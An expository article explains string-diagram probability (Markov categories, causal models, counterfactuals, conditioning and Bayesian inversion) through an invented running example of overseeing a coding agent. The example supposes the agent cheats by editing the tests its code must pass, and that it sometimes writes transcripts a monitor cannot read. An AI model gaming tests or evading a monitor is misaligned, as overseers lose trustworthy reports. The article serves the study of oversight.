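# String-diagram probability and the counterfactual queries of AI oversight

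## Counterfactual questions about AI systems and how to read a string diagram

A string diagram is a drawing of a process made up of smaller processes. Its wires represent variables, its boxes represent processes that turn input variables into output variables, and exact rules determine when two drawings mean the same thing. Researchers use these diagrams for quantum circuits, electrical circuits and computer programs. In probability theory, each box holds a table of probabilities, and all such boxes, together with the ways of joining them, form a Markov category. The name comes from *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (Fritz, 2019), which built on work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs.

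Researchers began expressing causal models in this notation a little earlier. A causal model records which variables influence which others, and how. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed much of the standard framework. *Causal Theories* (Fong, 2013), an Oxford master's thesis, showed how to turn the graph of a causal model into a string diagram. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023), written at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, extended the treatment to counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

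People who oversee AI systems often ask counterfactual questions. For example, an engineer who finds that a coding agent faked a test result may want to know whether a warning would have prevented it. The engineer cannot answer this from rates of cheating alone.

### A run that cheated

The following example, with invented numbers, is used throughout. An operator gives a coding agent a long series of tasks. Before each run, a fair coin toss decides whether the instructions include a warning that someone will audit the work. The agent cheats, for instance by editing the tests its code must pass, in 60% of unwarned runs and 50% of warned runs. In one particular unwarned run, the agent cheated. Would it still have cheated in that run if the operator had warned it?

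The answer has to take into account that the agent cheated in this run, because whatever led it to cheat might have been just as strong with a warning. The 50% rate for warned runs leaves this out, since it describes a new run about which nobody knows anything yet.

Causal researchers sort questions like these into three levels, known as Pearl's causal hierarchy. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels them seeing, doing and imagining:

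- **Seeing** concerns what one observation implies about another, written P(y | x). Among the logged runs that carried a warning, what share cheated?
- **Doing** concerns the effect of an action, written P(y | do(x)). If the operator adds a warning to the next run, how likely is the agent to cheat?
- **Imagining** concerns a different course for a case whose outcome is already known, written P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′). Given that this run had no warning and cheated, how likely is cheating in the same run with a warning?

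In the example, seeing and doing give the same number, 50%, because a coin flip determined which runs got the warning. If the operator had warned only the runs on tasks that make cheating more likely, the log would mix the effect of the warning with the effect of the task, and the two numbers would differ.

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states that a model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but generally not those above. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) defines each level as a formal language whose statements compare polynomials in probabilities. The levels differ in which probabilities may appear: plain ones, ones under an intervention, or joint ones across several interventions. The same paper credits a theorem on the strictness of the hierarchy to Bareinboim and colleagues (2022). The cheating run is small enough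 to show the gap between doing and imagining directly.

### Background variables

Suppose every run has a hidden number u from 1 to 10, all ten equally likely. It stands for everything about the run that the model leaves out. Together, u and whether there is a warning determine whether the agent cheats. Here are two such models.

| Hidden number u | Model A, unwarned | Model A, warned | Model B, unwarned | Model B, warned |
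|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | cheats | cheats | cheats | honest |
| 6 | cheats | honest | cheats | cheats |
| 7 to 10 | honest | honest | honest | cheats |

In both models, the agent cheats for six of the ten numbers without a warning and for five of the ten with one. Both models therefore match the log and give the same predictions for the next run, whether or not the operator gives a warning. The probability that the run that cheated would still have cheated if warned is five in six under model A but one in six under model B. Model B fits the rates exactly, and a million more runs with and without warnings would not rule it out, though it may seem perverse that a warning causes cheating in some runs that would otherwise have been honest.

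Both are *functional causal models*, also known as structural causal models. In Lorenz and Tull's definition, each variable the model explains is a deterministic function of its direct causes and one *background variable* that enters no other function. The background variables have no causes inside the model and account for all its randomness. Any table of probabilities over finitely many values can be produced by some functional model, and usually by many. Lorenz and Tull attribute the separation between the second and third levels of the hierarchy to this multiplicity of models. Answering a question about an individual run therefore requires an assumption beyond the rates, and a diagram can show where that assumption enters.

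### Channels, boxes and wires

The basic object in these diagrams is a *channel*: a map that sends each input to a probability distribution over outputs. Other names for the same thing are stochastic map and Markov kernel. When inputs and outputs take finitely many values, a channel is just a table. The agent's behaviour gives this one, labelled *cheat* in what follows:

| Input | cheats | honest |
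|---|---|---|
| unwarned | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| warned | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The entry f(y | x) is the probability of output y given input x. No entry is negative, and every row sums to one. A probability distribution is a channel with no input, so it has a single row. For the coin toss, that row has two entries of 0.5, one for each result.

A diagram shows a channel as a box, with its inputs as wires below and its outputs as wires above, and one reads upward. (Some authors draw from left to right instead.) Placing one box on top of another joins them *in sequence*. Suppose a monitoring program flags 80% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones, again invented figures. Stacking this *flag* box on the *cheat* box gives a new channel from warnings to flags. To compute it, one sums over the values on the wire between the boxes:

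(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> g(z | y) · f(y | x)

The symbol ∘ means "after". The chance of a flag is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52 for an unwarned run and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 for a warned run.

Boxes side by side run *in parallel*, and their probabilities multiply:

(f ⊗ g)(x, y | a, b) = f(x | a) · g(y | b)

Two *cheat* boxes side by side, one fed "unwarned" and the other "warned", share no randomness, so the result of one gives no information about the other. The chance that both runs cheat is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This diagram is right for an operator who reruns the agent with a warning. The tempting answer of 50% also relies on it, but the diagram leaves out any connection between the imagined run and the actual one.

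Two special boxes complete the notation. *Copying* is a wire that forks at a dot: it takes a value and outputs that value twice, with no randomness. *Discarding* is a wire that stops short: it takes a value and outputs nothing. Discarding one output of a box sums over that output, which statisticians call marginalising. With these pieces one can draw the joint distribution of warnings and cheating in the log:

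```
   W         C
   |         |
   |      [cheat]
   |         |
   +----o----+
        |
     [coin]
```

The diagram reads from the bottom up. The coin toss produces a value of W, the warning, and the dot copies it. One copy goes straight to the top as part of the record, and the other enters the *cheat* box, which produces C. The four joint probabilities are 0.3 for an unwarned run that cheats, 0.2 for an unwarned honest run, and 0.25 each for a warned run that cheats and a warned honest run.

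### The rules of a Markov category

A diagram is useful for calculation only if redrawing it cannot accidentally change the answer. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) compares string diagrams to the syntax of a programming language. A string diagram consists of elementary parts joined by two operations. Because of the equations between diagrams, there is no need to record the order in which the parts were joined, much as a·b·c needs no brackets.

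A Markov category is any collection of boxes that one can join in sequence and in parallel, with a copy box and a discard box for every type of wire, subject to the rules below. In the table, *id* is a bare wire, *swap* crosses two wires, and *del* is the discard box.

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Grouping does not matter in a sequence | (h ∘ g) ∘ f = h ∘ (g ∘ f) |
| A bare wire changes nothing | id ∘ f = f = f ∘ id |
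| Two sequences side by side equal two parallel layers, one on top of the other | (g ∘ f) ⊗ (g′ ∘ f′) = (g ⊗ g′) ∘ (f ⊗ f′) |
| Crossing two wires twice undoes the crossing | swap ∘ swap = id |
| Boxes slide through a crossing | swap ∘ (f ⊗ g) = (g ⊗ f) ∘ swap |
| To make three copies, split either of the first two | (copy ⊗ id) ∘ copy = (id ⊗ copy) ∘ copy |
| The two copies are interchangeable | swap ∘ copy = copy |
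| Copying and then discarding one copy changes nothing | (del ⊗ id) ∘ copy = id |
| Copying a pair means copying each member | copy on X ⊗ Y = (id ⊗ swap ⊗ id) ∘ (copy ⊗ copy) |
| Discarding a pair means discarding each member | del on X ⊗ Y = del ⊗ del |
| Discarding a box's output is the same as discarding its input | del ∘ f = del |

Grouping does not matter in parallel either, and adding empty space beside a box changes nothing.

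The last rule in the table involves the most probability theory. For a finite table of probabilities, it requires every row to sum to one. In a diagram, it lets the reader erase any box whose outputs are all discarded. For example, if nobody reads the monitor's flag, the reader can erase the monitor without changing the distribution of warnings and cheating.

A *copy-discard category* has the same structure without that last rule, so its boxes may lose probability. For example, a filter might let cheating runs through and stop honest ones. Placed after the *cheat* box with the input "unwarned", it leaves a total weight of 0.6, which no table whose rows sum to one can do. Lorenz and Tull work in this wider setting because such a filter lets them draw "given that the run cheated" inside the diagram. For finite sets, the wider setting consists of all tables with non-negative entries. Only boxes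 that obey the last rule are called channels, and the channels in any copy-discard category form a Markov category.

### Telling deterministic boxes from random ones

One plausible rule is missing from the table. Nothing there allows a box to slide through a copying dot, and for random boxes that move would be wrong. The boxes that permit it are the *deterministic* ones:

```
   Y     Y              Y     Y
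   |     |              |     |
   +--o--+             [f]   [f]
      |          =      |     |
     [f]                +--o--+
      |                    |
      X                    X
```

On the left, f runs once and the dot copies its result. On the right, the dot copies the input and f runs separately on each copy. In symbols, copy ∘ f = (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy.

The agent fails this test. With *cheat* in place of f and "unwarned" as the input, the two outputs of the left-hand drawing always match. Both indicate cheating with probability 0.6, and both indicate honesty with probability 0.4. The right-hand drawing has two runs, which both cheat with probability 0.36, are both honest with probability 0.16, and differ with probability 0.48. In general, if an output has probability p, the two drawings can be equal only when p = p², so p must be 0 or 1. Fritz uses the test as the definition of determinism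 in any Markov category, and for finite sets the maps that pass it are exactly the ordinary functions.

In the example, the left-hand drawing shows two copies of one transcript, and the right-hand drawing shows two runs on the same instructions. Ordinary algebraic notation can hide this difference. Piedeleu and Zanasi point out that the expression f(g(x), g(x), y) can mean either duplicating x and applying g twice, or applying g once and duplicating the result. For them the difference is in the amount of computation, since g may take a lot to run. When g is random, the two procedures can also give different probabilities.

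Determinism is also what the two models of the hidden number have in common, and the notation now gives them a compact form:

```
      C                   C
      |                   |
   [cheat]       =       [f]
      |                 |   |
      W                 W  [u]
```

The box labelled u produces a number from 1 to 10 with equal probability, and f is a deterministic box that looks up the outcome. The equation holds whether f is the function from model A or the one from model B. Fritz considers a candidate axiom called "randomness pushback", under which every box can be split in this way, and shows that it holds for finite sets and for Gaussian maps.

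### Three kinds of probability

Because the rules mention no numbers, one proof in diagrams covers every system that obeys them. Three systems matter most here.

The first, *finite sets* with tables of probabilities, is the setting of every numerical example so far. Composition is matrix multiplication, and the copy box is a table with a one wherever both outputs equal the input and zeros elsewhere.

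*Gaussian maps* describe continuous quantities with bell-shaped noise. A Gaussian map multiplies its input X by a matrix M and adds independent noise ξ with mean s and covariance C, so Y = MX + ξ. Composing it with a second map, which has matrix N, noise mean t and noise covariance D, gives a map with matrix NM, noise mean Ns + t and noise covariance NCNᵀ + D. For example, if Y is 2X plus noise of variance 1, and Z is 3Y plus noise of variance 4, then Z is 6X plus noise of variance 9 × 1 + 4 = 13. The determinism test also works for Gaussian maps. Copying after the map gives two outputs with the same noise, while copying before it gives two outputs with separate noise. These results agree only when the noise has zero variance.

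*Standard Borel spaces* cover nearly everything else that arises in practice, including the real line, finite sets, and finite or countable combinations of these. A channel now assigns a probability f(S | x) to each measurable set S of outputs, and an integral replaces the sum in the rule for composition. Restricting to these spaces excludes some odd cases that, as Fritz shows, pass the determinism test on arbitrary measurable spaces. One is a measure on an uncountable set that gives every measurable set probability 0 or 1 but does not concentrate on any single point. On standard Borel spaces, the deterministic channels are exactly the measurable functions. Conditional probabilities always exist on these spaces, as they do for finite sets and Gaussian maps, but can fail to exist on arbitrary measurable spaces.

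Some Markov categories contain no probabilities. In one of them, each table entry records only whether an output is possible. An overseer who cares about what an agent could do, but has no estimate of how often it would do it, can read the same diagrams this way.

### From a causal graph to a diagram

Causal models usually start from a directed acyclic graph, in which dots represent variables, arrows represent direct influence, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. To extend the running example, let D be the difficulty of the task, which is hard or easy with equal probability. The warning W and difficulty D both influence cheating C, which influences the flag F, so the arrows are W → C, D → C and C → F.

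The translation that Fong introduced, in the form that Lorenz and Tull give it, goes as follows. Draw one box for each variable, with an input wire for each of its direct causes and a single output wire. Copy that output once for every arrow that leaves the variable, and once more if the variable should appear in the final record. Then connect each copy to the box that needs it. If the record contains warnings, cheating and flags but not difficulty, the result is this:

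```
  W         C         F
  |         |         |
  |         |      [flag]
  |         |         |
  |         +----o----+
  |              |
  |          [ cheat ]
  |           |     |
  +-----o-----+     |
        |           |
     [coin]      [task]
```

The drawing translates line by line into a formula:

P(W, C, F) = Σ<sub>D</sub> P(F | C) · P(C | W, D) · P(W) · P(D)

Every box contributes one factor. The sum over D appears because the difficulty wire never reaches the top.

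So far the boxes are only names. A causal model supplies an *interpretation*, which assigns a set of values to each wire and a channel to each box. In this example, the *cheat* box now needs four rows. The agent cheats in 90% of unwarned runs on hard tasks and 30% on easy ones, and in 80% of warned runs on hard tasks and 20% on easy ones. Over difficulty, these rates average to the original 60% for unwarned runs and 50% for warned runs. Lorenz and Tull prove that choosing a causal model is equivalent to choosing a diagram of this kind with an interpretation.

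In Fong's formulation, all the diagrams that can be built from the boxes of a given graph form a category, called the *causal theory* of the graph. A model is a structure-preserving map from that category into another, such as finite sets with probability tables. Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-Calculus*, rebuild the causal theory as a free Markov category, in which two diagrams are equal only when the rules make them equal. They add the rule that discarding a box's output discards the box. Fong did not impose this rule, but they note that one of the main results of Fong's thesis requires it.

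The definition makes the channels in the boxes part of the model, even if they can't be recovered from the joint distribution. This matters for oversight because if the operator had never warned a run, any numbers in the "warned" rows of the *cheat* box would fit the log equally well, yet those rows determine what a warning would do. For this reason Lorenz and Tull define a causal model by its mechanisms, and treat the joint distribution as something the mechanisms produce.

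### Reading independence off the drawing

A causal graph restricts which variables can depend on each other, and the usual test for this, *d-separation*, is awkward to learn. It checks every path between two variables X and Y, given a set Z of known variables. A path is blocked if it contains a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B) where M is in Z. It is also blocked if it contains a collider (A → M ← B) where neither M nor anything downstream of M is in Z. If every path is blocked, X and Y are independent given Z.

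In *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, Fritz and Klingler (2022) replace the case distinctions with three operations on the diagram. The first discards every output other than X, Y and Z and erases the boxes that this makes redundant. The second cuts the wires in Z. The third checks whether X and Y are still connected. If they are not, they are independent given Z.

In the chain from warning through cheating to flag, cutting the C wire disconnects the *flag* box from the coin. So once we know what the agent did, the flag gives no further information about the warning. In this model, the monitor responds only to the agent's conduct. If warned and unwarned cheaters in a real log were flagged at different rates, the diagram would be wrong.

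If difficulty also affects how long a run takes, the diagram has a fork. Cheating and running time would then be correlated in the log, but cutting the difficulty wire would remove that correlation.

The collider is the case that most often misleads people. Suppose the record includes difficulty and we ask whether difficulty and warning are independent. If we discard cheating and flags, the *flag* box disappears, then the *cheat* box, and the two remaining pieces are not connected. Difficulty and warning are therefore independent, as expected when a coin decides on the warning. If cheating (C) is known instead, its wire is cut, but the *cheat* box stays and connects the difficulty and warning wires. Among unwarned runs that cheated, the share on hard tasks is (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.6 = 75%, while among warned runs that cheated it is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 80%. An analyst who studies only the runs that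 cheated will therefore find a link between warnings and difficulty, even though neither affects the other.

For ordinary causal graphs, Fritz and Klingler prove that their test agrees with the path-by-path version. They also prove that separation in the diagram guarantees conditional independence in any Markov category with conditionals, which includes all three systems described above. When every variable is observed, the converse holds: a distribution that satisfies all the independences the diagram requires can be built in the way the diagram shows. Variables that remain connected may be dependent, but they can still be independent if particular probabilities cancel out.

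### The causal reading is a further assumption

The rules of a Markov category make no reference to causes. The diagram drawn earlier for the log of warnings and cheating begins with a coin toss and feeds the warning into the *cheat* box. A second diagram could begin with a box that produces cheating with probability 0.55, and feed the result into a box that outputs "unwarned" with probability 6/11 after cheating and 4/9 after honest work. This second diagram obeys every rule and yields the same four joint probabilities. D-separation cannot distinguish the diagrams either, because neither implies any independence.

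The second diagram is absurd as a causal account, since it has the agent's conduct influence a coin that landed before the run began. But we reject it because of what we know about coins and the order of events, and the algebra does not include that knowledge.

According to Yin and Zhang, the causal reading also requires that each box stand for a separate mechanism, and that an intervention on a variable break that variable's own mechanism and leave the others unchanged. For the coding agent, this means that the table in the *cheat* box would stay the same if the operator stopped tossing coins and warned the agent on every run. That could be false if the agent learns over many runs that warnings are now universal and starts to treat them differently. The diagram would then need another wire.

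## Conditioning and Bayesian inversion

An overseer who sees that a run cheated may want to know how likely it is that the run carried a warning. The box that answers this question leads from conduct to warnings. It is the second box in the rejected diagram of the coding agent's log, which put cheating first and was absurd as a causal account. Conditioning produces this box from the joint distribution. For example, the probability that a run is unwarned and cheats is 0.3, and the probability that a run cheats is 0.55, so the probability that a cheating run was unwarned is 0.3/0.55 = 6/11.

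### Conditionals

Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, define conditioning by an equation between diagrams. Let ω be a joint distribution over X and Y, and let ω₁ be what remains after discarding Y. A *conditional* of ω, also known as a disintegration, is any channel c from X to Y for which

ω(x, y) = c(y | x) · ω₁(x)

holds for all x and y. The drawing has the same content:

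```
  X     Y              X     Y
  |     |              |     |
  |     |              |    [c]
  |     |      =       |     |
 [   ω   ]             +--o--+
                          |
                        [ω₁]
```

The right-hand side has the same shape as the first drawing of the log, with ω₁ in place of the coin and c in place of the *cheat* box. We need division only when we solve the equation for c over finite sets, which gives c(y | x) = ω(x, y) / ω₁(x) whenever ω₁(x) is not zero. The drawing makes sense in any Markov category, including those without numbers.

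Fritz allows the joint distribution to depend on an input as well. Comfort and Lemay (2025), in *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss*, write that condition out in symbols. For a channel f that takes A to a pair B and C, a conditional is a channel f|<sub>B</sub> with inputs B and A and output C such that

f = (id ⊗ f|<sub>B</sub>) ∘ (copy ⊗ id) ∘ (id ⊗ del ⊗ id) ∘ (f ⊗ id) ∘ copy

Reading from right to left, we copy the input a and run f on one copy. We then discard its second output, copy its first output b, and feed one copy of b into f|<sub>B</sub> together with the saved a. For finite sets, the equation becomes f(b, c | a) = f(b | a) · f|<sub>B</sub>(c | b, a).

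In the running example, let a be the warning, b the agent's conduct and c the difficulty of the task. The earlier figures of 75% and 80% for hard tasks among cheating runs are two rows of this conditional:

| Warning | Conduct | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| unwarned | cheats | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| unwarned | honest | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| warned | cheats | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| warned | honest | 0.2 | 0.8 |

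### Inverting an alarm

Monitoring usually supplies a channel in the wrong direction. Tests show how often an alarm sounds on bad runs and on good ones, whereas the person who hears the alarm wants to know whether the run is bad. *Bayesian inversion* turns the channel around. It needs a distribution σ over causes, the *prior*, as well as the channel c from causes to effects. Cho and Jacobs combine the two into a joint distribution and take its conditional in the other direction. The result is a channel d from effects to causes:

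```
  X     Y            X     Y
  |     |            |     |
  |    [c]          [d]    |
  |     |            |     |
  +--o--+     =      +--o--+
     |                  |
    [σ]                [c]
                        |
                       [σ]
```

In symbols, c(y | x) · σ(x) = d(x | y) · (c ∘ σ)(y). Dividing by the last factor gives Bayes' formula.

Suppose that 1% of runs misbehave, and that an alarm sounds in 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones. The joint probabilities are as follows.

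| | Alarm | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad run | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Good run | 0.0495 | 0.9405 | 0.99 |
| Total | 0.0585 | 0.9415 | 1 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the inverse channel. After an alarm, the probability of misbehaviour is 0.009 / 0.0585 = 0.154. After silence, it is 0.001 / 0.9415, or about 0.001. In 10,000 runs, the alarm would sound 585 times, and 495 of those alarms would be false.

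The inverse depends on the prior even though the alarm does not. If the developers tested the same alarm on a set in which half the runs were bad, 94.7% of the alarms would be correct. That figure would be much too high for a deployment in which one run in a hundred is bad.

When there are several pieces of evidence, the position of the copy dot shows whether their errors are independent. If two such alarms watch each run and err independently, the diagram copies the run's status into two separate alarm boxes. When both sound, the probability of misbehaviour is 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.002475), about 0.77. If the second alarm merely repeats the first, the dot belongs above a single alarm box, and the probability stays at 0.154. Cho and Jacobs use the pattern with separate boxes to describe the naive Bayes classifier, a standard machine-learning method. From a textbook table of 14 days, they extract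 four channels, from whether people played to the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Inverting all four together gives a probability of 0.205 that people play on a sunny, cool, humid and windy day.

Conditionals and Bayesian inverses can each be constructed from the other. To get a conditional of Y given X from a joint distribution by inversion, we treat the pair (X, Y) as the cause and its X part as the effect. The inverse takes each x to a distribution over pairs, and discarding the X part leaves the conditional.

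### Why conditioning composes badly

Conditioning is an exception to the usual rule that one can work out the boxes in a diagram separately and then join them. Let *keep* be a box that takes a run's status, sounds the alarm at the usual rates, and passes the status on only if the alarm sounds. It gives a bad run weight 0.9 and a good run weight 0.05. Applied to the prior, it leaves weight 0.009 on bad runs and 0.0495 on good ones. Rescaling these to sum to one gives the correct probability of a bad run given the alarm, 0.154.

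Suppose an engineer rescales each row of *keep* separately before attaching it to the prior, so that the weight for bad runs goes from 0.9 to 1 and the weight for good runs goes from 0.05 to 1. The box then passes every run unchanged, and the probability of misbehaviour returns to 1%, its value before the alarm. The rescaling has erased the ratio of 0.9 to 0.05, which was the evidence the alarm provided.

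*Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) proves a weaker rule. If n stands for rescaling, then n(g ∘ f) equals n(g ∘ n(f)), though it generally differs from n(g) ∘ n(f). One may therefore rescale the result so far at any stage, but not a later box on its own. Probabilistic programs, which draw random values and weight them by evidence, rely on this rule when they rescale partway through a computation.

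The *keep* box loses weight, so it needs the wider setting of copy-discard categories. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) introduced *partial Markov categories* for evidence of this kind. These are copy-discard categories in which every map has a conditional. In the paper's main example, the weight missing from a row of a table is the probability of failure.

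### Comparators and caps

*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) gives rules for drawing evidence inside a diagram. It starts with a *comparator*, a box with two inputs of the same type and one output. If the inputs agree, the comparator passes on their common value with weight 1. If they differ, it outputs nothing. Copying a value and then comparing the copies therefore changes nothing. By another rule, the Frobenius equation, comparing two wires and copying the result is the same as copying one wire and comparing one of the copies with the other wire.

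A *cap* is a comparator whose output goes to a discard, leaving only the weight, which is 1 for equal inputs and 0 for unequal ones. It is drawn as a wire that bends back down, so it can turn an output into an input.

*Partial Markov Categories* illustrates comparison with an old puzzle. A governor pardons one of three prisoners, A, B and C, at random. Prisoner A asks the warden to name someone who will be executed. The warden never lies and never names A, and chooses between B and C at random if A has the pardon. There are four possible cases:

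| Pardoned | Warden names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/6 |
| A | C | 1/6 |
| B | C | 1/3 |
| C | B | 1/3 |

The warden names B. Comparing the warden's answer with "B" removes the two cases in which the answer was C, leaving weight 1/6 on A and 1/3 on C. After rescaling, A has the pardon with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. The tempting answer of one half each comes from attaching the evidence to the wire for the pardon instead of the wire for the warden's answer, which removes only the case in which B has the pardon. An overseer can make the same mistake by treating "the monitor reported no cheating" as "no cheating occurred".

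### The normalisation box and its removal

Rescaling appears in the diagram as a dashed outline, the *normalisation box*. For each input separately, it divides the weights of the outputs by their total. In the alarm example, with M for misbehaviour and A for the alarm, the inverse channel looks like this:

```
      M
      |
 .....|................
 :    |     +----+    :
 :    |     |    |    :
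 :    |  [alarm] |    :
 :    |     |    |    :
 :    +--o--+    |    :
 :       |       |    :
 :    [prior]    |    :
 ................|.....
                 |
                 A
```

The evidence enters at the bottom, and the cap compares it with the output of the alarm box. If the evidence is "alarm", the diagram inside the outline gives 0.009 for a bad run and 0.0495 for a good one, and the outline rescales these to 0.154 and 0.846.

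Since rescaling depends on everything inside the outline, a calculation needs rules about what may cross it. Jacobs and colleagues use these:

- Two unconnected parts can have separate outlines.
- A channel at the top of the outline can move outside, because it leaves the total weight unchanged.
- Copy dots and discards can move outside too.
- An outline around something already normalised has no effect, so two nested outlines reduce to one.

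Lorenz and Tull had already stated most of these rules. They let one shrink an outline but gave no general way to get rid of it. Jacobs and colleagues added a removal rule:

```
      Y
      |
 .....|................
 :    |     +----+    :          Y
 :    |     |    |    :          |
 :    +--o--+    |    :     =    |
 :       |       |    :          |
 :      [ω]      |    :          Y
 ................|.....
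                 |
                 Y
```

The rule requires ω to have *full support*, meaning that every value has positive probability. Given evidence y, the inside outputs y with weight ω(y). Rescaling divides this weight by itself, so y comes out with probability 1, as it would on a bare wire.

With this rule the alarm calculation takes three steps:

1. Inside the outline, use the inversion equation to replace the prior, the copy dot and the alarm box. In their place go the overall distribution of alarms (0.0585 and 0.9415), a copy dot and the inverse channel d.
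2. Move d out through the top of the outline.
3. The outline now contains only the distribution of alarms, a copy dot and a cap. Both probabilities are positive, so replace the outline with a wire.

Only d is left, with the evidence as its input. Even in a larger network, each step involves only a few boxes. Jacobs and colleagues demonstrate this on a fault tree, a diagram of how component faults combine into a system failure. They condition on a gate that fails if either of two faults occurs, one with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/3. If the gate has failed, the second fault is present with probability (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. Passing this result up through the rest of the tree gives a system failure probability of 1/8 if the gate has failed and 0 if it has not.

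The final diagram covers every possible piece of evidence at once. Jacobs and colleagues suggest computing such channels in advance for recurring situations, for example in medicine. Counterfactual queries use the same construction, with the evidence in one world and the answer in another.

The removal rule also has a version in which a channel c replaces ω. This version has a stricter condition, that c must give every output positive probability for *every* input, which is possible only when there are finitely many outputs. An alarm that never missed a bad run would fail this condition, since silence would have probability zero on bad runs. The three-step calculation above would still work, because silence would have positive probability overall.

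### Evidence with probability zero

Suppose the monitor can also output "error", which has probability zero under the model, and an error then appears. The inversion equation for this output is 0 = d(x | error) · 0, which every distribution over good and bad runs satisfies.

In a Markov category, d must still return a proper distribution for "error", but the choice of distribution is arbitrary. Conditionals are thus unique only *almost surely*, which for finite sets means that any two agree on all evidence with positive probability. Requiring full uniqueness would leave no room for different probabilities because, as Comfort and Lemay recall from Fritz, a Markov category with conditionals has unique ones only if any two maps with the same inputs and outputs are equal.

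A partial Markov category also allows a row of zeros. The normalisation box of Jacobs and colleagues produces this row automatically, since they define the rescaling of zero to be zero. This convention also explains the full-support condition. If "error" has probability zero, the outline in the removal rule passes "alarm" and "silent" but blocks "error", so a bare wire can't replace it.

The definition of a partial Markov category allows the row of zeros but does not require it. *Order in Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer it. The paper orders the conditionals of a map and shows that, for finite sets, there is always a smallest one, which is zero wherever the evidence is impossible and so contains no "junk". This convention is safer for monitoring software because an operator who sees a total of zero can tell that the model has failed,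 while an arbitrary 3% or 60% would look like any other result.

*Partializations of Markov categories* (Shah Mohammed, 2025) studies a different kind of partiality, in which channels are defined on some inputs and undefined on the rest, with no loss of probability where they are defined. Suppose an agent writes 5% of its transcripts in a format that a monitor cannot read. Tables with missing weight would give the monitor's verdict a total weight of 0.95. Under Shah Mohammed's rule for composition, the combined process is undefined, because the agent's output does not always fall within the monitor's domain. Conditionals still exist in this setting, but the ones Shah Mohammed constructs have the largest possible domain, so they again assign arbitrary distributions to impossible evidence.

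### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Sometimes the overseer is only 80% sure that the alarm sounded. The two standard ways to update on such evidence, one from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the other from Pearl, give very different results here.

*Jeffrey's rule* takes the evidence to be a distribution t over the possible observations and feeds it into the inverse channel, giving d ∘ t. The probability of misbehaviour is

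0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.123

*Pearl's rule* takes the evidence to be a weight q(y) for each observation. It multiplies the prior probability of each cause x by Σ<sub>y</sub> c(y | x) · q(y) and then rescales. With weights 0.8 for the alarm and 0.2 for silence:

| | Prior | Weight of the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad run | 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.0074 |
| Good run | 0.99 | 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23 | 0.2277 |

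The probability of misbehaviour is 0.0074 / 0.2351 ≈ 0.031, a quarter of Jeffrey's figure.

Pearl's rule fits a source of known reliability. Suppose the overseer did not hear the alarm but has a faulty log, which shows an alarm with probability 0.8 if one sounded and 0.2 if none did. *Partial Markov Categories* includes a rule for inverting two channels in sequence by inverting each one relative to the distribution that reaches it and composing the inverses in reverse order. Because alarms are rare, a log entry showing an alarm raises the probability that one sounded only from 0.0585 to 0.199. Applying the inverse of the alarm channel to this updated probability gives 0.031 again.

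Jeffrey's rule fits when 80% is the overseer's final probability that the alarm sounded, after allowing for how rare alarms are. For instance, an investigator may have examined several damaged records and concluded that the alarm probably sounded. To raise the probability from 0.0585 to 0.8, the records together must have been about 64 times as likely if the alarm sounded as if it didn't. The rule also assumes that the records are evidence about the agent's conduct only through what they show about the alarm. If they included part of the agent's transcript, the overseer would need a larger diagram.

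The two rules also treat repeated evidence differently. If a second faulty log with independent errors also shows an alarm, Pearl's rule raises the probability of misbehaviour to 0.077, because the second alarm is new evidence. An investigator who repeats the 80% opinion adds no information, so Jeffrey's rule leaves the probability at 0.123. If someone says only "I'm 80% sure", the overseer has to ask what the number means before choosing a rule.

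Each rule improves a different measure of fit:

- Pearl's update never lowers the *validity* of the evidence, its average weight under the current beliefs. In the example with one log, validity rises from 0.235 to 0.246. *Order in Partial Markov Categories* derives this result from an abstract version of the inequality E[X]² ≤ E[X²].
- Jeffrey's update reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution of observations lies from the evidence. Here the predicted rate of alarms moves from 5.9% to 15.5%, towards the 80%, and the divergence falls from 1.78 to 1.03.

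When the observation is certain, the two rules give the same result, which is 0.154 in the example. *Partial Markov Categories* proves this equality in any partial Markov category with comparators.

### Which settings have conditionals

All the calculations so far used finite sets. Other settings differ in whether conditionals exist and in how to find them:

| Setting | Does every map have a conditional? | How to find one |
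|---|---|---|
| Finite sets | Yes | Divide the joint probability by the marginal |
| Tables of possible outputs | Yes | Keep the outputs compatible with the evidence |
| Gaussian maps | Yes | Use a matrix formula |
| Standard Borel spaces | Yes | Use Bayes' formula if there are densities |
| Arbitrary measurable spaces | No | |

Cho and Jacobs rely on a classical theorem that guarantees a conditional from X to Y for any X, as long as Y is standard Borel. The theorem guarantees only that the conditional exists, and some conditionals are not computable.

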